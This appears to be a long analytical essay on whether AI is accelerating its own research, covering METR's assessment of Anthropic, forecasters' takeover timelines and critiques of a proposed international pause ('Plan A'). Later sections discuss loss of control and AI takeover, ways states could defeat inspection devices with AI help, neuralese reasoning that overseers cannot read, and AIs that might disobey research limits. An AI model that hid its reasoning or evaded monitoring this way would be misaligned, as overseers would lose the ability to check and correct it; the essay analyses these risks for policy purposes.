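Even with enough compute, AI might improve only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it made that step a million times as efficient, the whole process would still need half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect it because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than others.

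Some algorithms can also improve only so much. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other methods have improved a thousandfold and may still improve much more.

A METR experiment gives some evidence that AI agents run out of improvements early. It measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, on a given budget. Human contributors achieve a 1% speed-up for roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from one run on one problem, and newer agents may get further.

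Many past improvements also worked only because models were getting larger. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold didn't depend on scale. If future improvements also need ever larger training runs, better algorithms won't achieve much on a fixed stock of chips.

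But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because those were the models companies were building. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models have partly overcome this limit by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that work. AI research suits this approach better than biology does, because an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result.

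The loop might therefore accelerate while most other abilities don't. It needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and an AI may learn those by practicing on tasks whose results can be checked quickly, which doesn't teach it to run a company or treat a patient. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would produce striking results in mathematics and software, but it wouldn't amount to superintelligence unless the AI also found ways to learn other things much faster, which they think is possible.

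Better AI could also speed up progress by bringing in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next AI. This process is slower than AI improving its own software, but it could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone couldn't.

### The time for one turn

The doubling formula also assumes that every small gain immediately helps produce the next one. But AI research goes in steps, because a better training method speeds up research only after a company has used it to build a better model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, and shows that singular growth depends on it far more than on how much each generation improves.

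To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop must turn infinitely many times before then, so the time per turn must shrink toward zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Halving the time with each turn would be fast enough. If successive turns take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. If no turn can be shorter than some minimum, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements become.

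In the example with E at 1.5, suppose each turn takes three months, about as long as a large training run, and the gain from each turn depends on efficiency at the start of that turn. After 21 months, when the continuous formula has reached infinity, efficiency has risen only about 17-fold. It passes 1,000-fold after 33 months, instead of 20 under the continuous formula. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly, and efficiency remains finite at every date.

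If a turn could never more than double efficiency, growth would settle at one doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. Ord finds this kind of outcome quite plausible. As AI replaces people in the loop, each turn gets shorter and progress speeds up. Once the turns can't get shorter, progress continues at a fast, steady exponential rate and later levels off as the possible improvements run out.

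Some turns are much shorter than three months. It can take an agent seconds to rewrite the software around a model, while designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. But Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

Progress could still be dangerously fast without anything close to singular growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. That could easily produce a takeoff of a year or two.

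Ord also warns that no measurement of the elasticity over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the elasticity can change as AI improves. A value above 1 is still evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

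## What has been measured so far

The most direct test of whether AI is speeding up its own development is to compare how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before. Measuring how much of the research AI does is less direct, because a company can automate a lot of work without getting better models any sooner. Productivity surveys are even weaker evidence, because people struggle to estimate how much faster a tool makes them.

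### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees working on it, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

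In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the material METR saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

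Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on something Anthropic had removed, but outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

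Most of the METR team now think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz reports that the team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

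### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company can also apply to unreleased models. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

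Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

The estimate also depends on how the index treats difficult tasks. A capability score has no natural unit, so someone must decide how far apart to place a hard task and a very hard one. The wider the gap, the more a new model appears to have improved when it solves the very hard task. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

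Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also warns that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later improvement look larger. The 1.9 figure therefore compares one company with its own past, and the acceleration across the industry could be considerably smaller.

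### Why METR ruled out compute

Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the faster progress only if it had started growing faster. If compute had tripled every year, for example, it would have added about 7 points a year on Epoch AI's scale both before and after that date, since each doubling adds about 4.5 points. METR examined Anthropic's compute figures and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

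Anthropic's result is more striking than a doubling suggests. If compute and better algorithms had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute kept supplying the same amount, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much for the total to double. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's algorithms are improving three times as fast by January 2027 as they would without AI. Anthropic's figure isn't strictly comparable, since some of its gain came from other sources, such as new staff.

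METR's finding about compute applies only to training. Anthropic may also have spent much more on running AI agents, but that spending would be one way AI speeds up research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

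METR based that 80% on interviews, surveys and internal data, including evidence the public can't see, rather than on an experiment. It had excluded faster growth in training compute, and it thought the staff's accounts were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. To measure AI's share directly, Anthropic would have to take AI tools away from some of its research teams for months and compare their progress with that of the others.

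In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, with AI's share growing afterwards. Progress may therefore have started to speed up before AI was the main reason. This weakens the simplest explanation, that AI became good enough at research in October 2025 to start the acceleration by itself.

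Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, largely accepted the report. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what caused the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it.

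### What public models show

Public data show an earlier acceleration, but with a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models. Progress can therefore speed up because people invent a better kind of model, without AI speeding up AI research.

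In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looked for signs of a further acceleration in 2026. Todd explains that Epoch AI thinks a faster trend began in early 2024. Since then the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 14 or 15 for the trend since 2024. The best public models therefore show little sign of the doubling that METR found inside Anthropic.

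Whether Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend depends on the index used. Outside estimates placed it on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's index it was about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Anthropic's rate of progress had risen by a factor of either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the analyst ended the old trend and started the new one.

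One model's result isn't enough to tell a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. Todd considered that Mythos Preview might be a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or the result of extra compute. The next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only one point above the old trend. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score was weak evidence of how far Anthropic's best systems had advanced.

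The unreleased models provided better evidence because they continued the faster rise. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added the new unreleased models. Anyone who follows only public launches will miss such evidence, since a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it.

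### Time horizons

Time horizons point to faster progress too. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates for several models, from which the average doubling times follow.

| Model | Released | Length of task for a skilled person | Average doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
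| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

These doubling times are rough because they depend on four models and rounded figures. Opus 4.6 alone doubled the record GPT-5.2 had set two months before. If METR had estimated eight hours for Opus 4.6, the last doubling time would be more than four months, and the table would show no acceleration after GPT-5.

The measure also lacks tasks difficult enough for the most capable models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that most of the tasks take people eight hours or less. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and others that it usually fails. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results show that its horizon is long but barely distinguish 20 hours from 200. In May 2026 METR said it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

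METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive to make. To show that a task takes a month, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend a month on it, preferably several times. The measure therefore stopped working just as AI began to attempt projects long enough to matter for automating research.

### How much research AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades AI's role in each piece of research from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy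 in any area.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help people with the remaining work. This fits what staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though they saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

The period from February to August is too short to support a precise extrapolation. Claude would lead 90% of the research around the end of 2027 if its share kept rising in a straight line, or by about February 2027 if it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, and even if a company automated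 90% of its research, the decisions still made by people could limit its progress.

Anthropic's measure also has weaknesses, because companies have no standard way to divide research into tasks or grade those tasks, and because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has asked others to publish similar figures. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but a target date doesn't show how much research its models do now.

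### Warning thresholds

AI companies also publish judgements about whether their models have reached dangerous levels of ability. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one of the indicators in the private version to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

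In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

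Anthropic's published estimates have risen since then. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 1.7 times in the later Haiku card. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities. McCandlish said that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

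A threshold at a factor of 2 is hard to apply when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. A company could honestly report a figure just below the threshold while an outside evaluator, using the same data, reports one just above it. Regulators using such thresholds would need to decide in advance who makes the estimate and what happens when the range includes the threshold.

### Code, surveys and trials

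Evidence about individual productivity is plentiful, but it is hard to infer the pace of AI progress from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI coding tools became capable. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

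Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold increase would mean for research (Kwa 2026). He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The true gain would be smaller if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, or if engineers use it for work that previously wasn't worth doing.

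Surveys give larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated in October that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered by clicking emoji and had little reason to think carefully.

Even if the figure of 12 were right, it wouldn't mean that Anthropic's models improved 12 times as fast. Suppose staff work takes up 55% of the time needed to build a better model, and the rest is spent waiting for experiments and training runs. Making staff 12 times as fast would then only about double the overall pace. A large personal gain is compatible with METR's estimate, but it can't confirm that estimate unless we know how much of the time is spent waiting.

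METR (2026) ran a more careful survey about the use of AI around March 2026, asking separately about speed and the value of what people produced. The two can differ because someone who finishes three times as many tasks may be doing many that matter less. METR still warns that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, and it uses surveys only alongside other evidence.

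In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which tasks developers do with AI and which without, then compare the times, so nobody has to judge their own speed. But METR reported in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its trial of software developers had become unreliable. Developers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part, because they would have to do some of the work without it. METR measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times and thought this selection made the figures too low.

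This uncertainty has a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project has used a simple model in which the coding speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. When Kokotajlo used the model, his median estimate of the speed-up was 2, so the growing quantity was 1. If the speed-up were really 1.04, that quantity would be 0.04 and would need between four and five doublings to reach 1.

### The sceptics' evidence

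Ramez Naam, one of the writers Smith cites on diminishing returns, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat, so he sees little sign of an intelligence explosion. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's results, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve at tasks that a computer or an examiner can easily grade, while OpenAI tested how well its own models can do research.

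Both findings could be true if AI helps researchers with programming and analysis but can't yet take over whole projects. Anthropic's staff described roughly this to METR. McCandlish also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Flat results would therefore be weak evidence against an acceleration that comes mostly from assistance, but stronger evidence against a takeoff soon, because that would require AI to do the difficult parts too.

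The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that each unit of AI progress takes more research effort than the last. METR measured the speed of progress, which can increase even as each gain takes more effort. If a point on the index takes 50% more research effort than it did a year ago, a company that puts in three times as much effort will still gain points twice as fast.

METR says in its summary that a large acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and dependence on growing compute. Other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Millions of hours of AI labour could be such an input. METR and the two economists disagree only if diminishing returns are already strong enough to cancel the benefit of this extra labour. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

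If better algorithms make each chip more useful, companies should be willing to pay more for compute. Todd found that compute prices might be trending upwards. But ordinary growth in the number of customers would also raise prices, so this is only weak evidence that algorithms are making chips more useful.

### What one year of data can show

Together, the measurements make it likely that progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025 or early 2026 and that AI now contributes substantially. The evidence from other companies is much more limited. The measurements don't establish how long the acceleration will last, because one year of faster progress is consistent with several futures.

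Anthropic's pace could have jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, or it could have risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 times that level over the year, which would give the same average. In the second case, the company would now be progressing almost 50% faster than the average suggests. METR reports hints that some growth rates have risen further recently, and it lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

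If the pace stayed at 1.9 times the old rate, the next two years would bring just under four years of progress at the old rate. That figure would be about eight years if the pace doubled every year, and about three if it fell steadily back to its old level over the two years. All three paths start from the same measured pace, and only the one that keeps doubling would resemble a fast takeoff.

METR looked for obstacles that could stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. It also looked only a year ahead, and a long period of powerful but controllable AI could still begin with a year or two of rapid progress before the limits took effect.

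A doubled pace also doesn't show that the feedback loop has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for mid-2026 is a 9% gain per index point, below the threshold of 15%, so the acceleration could still fade as ideas get harder to find. METR's result makes a stronger loop more plausible, but testing this directly would require knowing whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last.

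### How forecasters reacted

After the report, Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. In a later post, Mowshowitz quotes the group as saying that all its forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

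Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that benchmark progress would speed up as it did. The group calculates from METR's figures that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland now fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, which could happen before or after a superhuman researcher arrives.

Christiano, long associated with the view that takeoff will be gradual, has also become more alarmed. He told Patel that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output that his 2018 definition of a slow takeoff requires.

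Mowshowitz shares their concern but is more cautious about the date. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He thinks some people are overreacting to the METR report, and that those who changed their minds most should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same trend.

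The AI Futures forecasters say METR's report influenced them more than any other source, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. If Anthropic's next few models fell back to the old trend, much of the reason for moving the dates earlier would disappear. The case for a start in 2027 would become much stronger if those models continued the rise and other companies' unreleased models showed the same pattern.

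## Whether a pause at expert level could hold

If AI can do the whole job of AI research as soon as these forecasters now expect, governments will have little time to agree on a pause, and keeping to it may be harder than agreeing to it. In Plan A, expert-level AI runs in data centres around the world from 2035 to 2040. The people in charge of those data centres would have the chips and most of the knowledge needed for an intelligence explosion, so the pause would last only as long as all of them chose not to start one.

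### The compute overhang

Plan A restricts new algorithms much more tightly than new chips. Tom Davidson objects to this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The chips create a compute overhang, meaning computing power that builds up during a pause and would speed up progress if the pause ended. Davidson compares them to dry tinder that a city uses to put up huge buildings for studying a fire it has halted outside its gates.

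Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates. The project expects the world's AI compute to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then by between 26% and 100% a year until 2040. Three years of fivefold growth would multiply compute by about 125, which Davidson rounds to 100. Another year of fivefold growth, followed by six years at about 58%, would multiply it by a further 80, which he also rounds to 100. The project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

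| Year the agreement collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

Davidson assumes the starting length of one year. The factor of five has to hold for four tenfold increases in a row, which nobody has tested. If each increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three months in 2033 and three weeks in 2040.

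Kokotajlo warns that if a pause collapsed, the renewed race might have up to a hundred times as much compute, but this may understate the danger. At his own project's growth rates, the world would have that much compute by about 2033. A collapse after that would be worse because the race would have even more.

The figure of 14 hours is probably much too short. In the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter points out that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to show a result, take the same time however many chips a project has. Ord's argument about generation times rests on the same limit. Suppose these steps take up four weeks of a year-long explosion. At 25 times the speed, the other 48 weeks shrink to about two, and the explosion takes about six weeks. At 625 times the speed, it still takes about four weeks. That would give other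 countries far more time to respond than 14 hours, but far less than a year.

Algorithms accumulate as well as chips. The Consortium decides which published ones are too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to build superintelligence during the 2030s. If any of them could do so secretly within a week, the others would be tempted to do it first.

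How much harm the overhang does depends on what would have happened without a pause. Davidson says that if an explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could supply the missing chips and make possible the disaster it is meant to prevent. People who believe in compute bottlenecks therefore have the most reason to worry about the overhang.

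Davidson's arithmetic covers only the speed of an explosion, which isn't the only source of danger. An explosion in 2040 would begin after ten more years of alignment research. If that research had gone well, a fast explosion then could be safer than a slower one in 2031.

### The threat to destroy the chips

The plan proposes mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the overhang, which Davidson had raised when he commented on a draft. The United States would build almost all its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If one side caught the other cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that the foreign sites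 would let a country do this without bloodshed or a world war. Each side would also keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond the other's reach, so that a new race would start from roughly the old balance.

Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice a breach in time. If they took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. A government could tamper with the monitoring devices or look for indirect ways around them, and it could set millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses. He therefore suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse such work, but admits that inspectors need to study these weaknesses to fix them.

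*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes a similar objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. Plan A does better on this point because its inspectors would have devices inside the data centres, but the inspectors would also have much less time.

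A government that expected to be caught could still copy its results to a safe place before it lost its chips. Plan A's limit on data leaving a research site would make a large model slow to copy. But the description of a better algorithm takes up very little space, and a government that had defeated the monitors might have defeated the limit too.

Even if the other side detected the cheating quickly, it would also have to destroy the chips quickly. The cheating government would have had time to prepare, and might disrupt its rival's forces, fly in troops to defend the data centres, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in the chips. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military well away from its own data centres and from the countries that host them.

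A third power would make a pause harder to maintain. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within America's reach and others only within China's, so the United States could no longer stop a European project by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centres America couldn't reach, and China and Europe might be breaking the pause together.

### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

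Davidson worries most that a country able to destroy the chips would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, Russia's ability to strike back gives the United States a reason not to attack. But Plan A relies on an attack to enforce the agreement. Suppose the United States started a secret intelligence explosion. China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage China from punishing the breach.

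Carrying out its threat of destruction would also leave China further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's AI compute in 2040, China has 20% and other countries have 45%. The chips in cold storage are split 80%, 8% and 12%, as compute was before the agreement. China's compute would therefore fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it, and the Americans might keep whatever they had learned. Chinese leaders would do this only if they firmly believed that a fast explosion would endanger everyone, including themselves. Davidson expects such beliefs to weaken as presidents and public opinion change. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheating side to win.

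The threat would have to cover more than data centres, because by the late 2030s billions of robots could quickly rebuild chip factories, and the factories could fill new data centres. Plan A therefore puts robots and factories in special economic zones that the rival can also destroy. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater resistance to this arrangement.

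The threat of nuclear retaliation has a similar weakness. A country already hit by missiles would gain nothing by destroying its attacker's cities, yet governments have taken the threat seriously for decades. A large nuclear attack would be unmistakable, though, while the first sign of a secret intelligence explosion might be an odd reading from a monitoring device. A leader would have to decide within days whether that reading justified wrecking two economies.

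One of Davidson's suggestions is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be ruinous. People would also have to trust AI with a major military decision during a pause that exists because they don't yet trust it.

### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. If the number of chips stayed at its 2030 level, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take roughly as long a few years later. Inspectors who needed three weeks to prove a breach would still have most of that year left. Better software would gradually speed up an explosion too, but governments would already be using the new methods, so a cheat would have fewer forbidden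 methods to exploit.

The AI Futures Project prefers to add chips partly because large models are easier to supervise. A company with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text. With fewer chips, it would need cleverer methods to reach the same ability, which might include "neuralese", where a model reasons in internal codes that people can't read. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage of adding chips. But he thinks people will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually, and could do so with the help of weaker AI that is easier to align.

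The project's other reason is that algorithms, unlike data centres, leak to secret projects. In the discussion of its post *Additional research for Plan A*, the project estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the agreement began. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting any that inspectors later found. If the legal projects increased their compute 100-fold by 2033, a hidden project that started with 1% of the total would have only 0.01%. If governments froze hardware, the hidden project would keep its 1% and could copy every algorithmic improvement that leaked.

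That would be a serious danger if somebody found a very efficient algorithm. One reader compared the hidden chips with the human brain, using the same estimate as Erdil, 10^15 calculations a second. By that measure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents match at least 1.5 million brains.

Davidson would reduce the leak by improving security and choosing algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips or on special hardware. Research by Gundlach and colleagues gives the second idea some support. Nearly all the efficiency gains they traced to particular innovations depended on scale, so a small hidden project might gain little from the algorithms it copied.

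He argues for starting with software mainly because governments could then change their minds more easily. If they found they couldn't trust the new systems, they could allow more chips, although building them would take a while. If they had started with chips and then found they couldn't detect cheating quickly, they would have to persuade owners to destroy factories and data centres worth enormous sums. This argument is strongest in the first years of an agreement, when nobody would know how well inspection worked.

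Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he thinks the AI Futures Project isn't either. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan based on limiting compute could meet his objection and would be easier to enforce. But that version would weaken political support for the agreement. The project thinks an agreement will last longer if people keep seeing progress and receive a share of the gains, and a ban on new chip factories would remove much of the growth that pays for that share.

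### What a billion experts might discover

Some readers of the scenario doubt that huge numbers of expert-level AIs could work for years without producing superintelligence, whatever rules governments made. Kokotajlo hopes that a billion of them could solve alignment in a few years. AIs capable of that could probably also work out how to build a much better AI.

Plan A depends on the difference between having a design for superintelligence and building one. Somebody would still have to train the system, and inspectors would be watching every known data centre large enough to do it. A supporting argument from the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is that today's language models acquire difficult new skills mainly when developers train the next model, which is slow. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person therefore doesn't learn 100 times as fast. If governments banned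 new training, the AIs would stay about as skilled as they already were, unless someone found a way for them to keep learning while they worked.

The commenter who made this argument doubts that language models are about to cause an intelligence explosion, but still worries about the overhang, because sales of these models pay for chips that would make any later breakthrough more dangerous.

Inspectors would have little chance of stopping a breakthrough that needed only a few chips. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that such breakthroughs seem rare, but that they would be a greater concern if Plan A led to much more effort to find them. The plan could easily do so, since even a thousandth of the thinking that a billion expert-level AIs could do in a year would far exceed all the AI research people have ever done. To hold the pause, governments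 would therefore have to restrict what the AIs study as well as what companies train, and the AIs might not obey.

### Optimism about governments

Richard Ngo, who helped critique and improve Plan A while it was being written, published a critique called "Selective Optimism", which Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ngo describes Plan A as an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell its recommendations from details included for realism. This makes it hard to judge whether the pause would hold, which would require a real American government to make the story's good decisions under pressure for a decade.

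Larsen replied that a supplement to the scenario separates the hopes from the predictions. Ngo had also suggested removing the dates and slowing the handover to AI. Mowshowitz thinks a story without dates would be useless, but says the authors agree that a slower handover would be better.

Other critics doubt that any government would sign. Kyle Corbitt can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the Americans could easily hit data centres there. Mowshowitz expects such resistance to fade if the economic benefits are large enough. He points to the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed lockdowns and handed out trillions of dollars, which hardly anyone would have predicted in January 2020. The pandemic shows that governments can do extraordinary things in an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence that they could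 keep doing them for ten years.

Naam, who also doubts that a software explosion is possible, objects to the restrictions themselves. He accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarian rule, but thinks their proposals would lead to it and violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of both a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control to hostile AI. Mowshowitz replies that free countries already restrict people more severely for worse reasons, and that Naam compares the plan with an imaginary future in which unrestricted AI causes no disaster.

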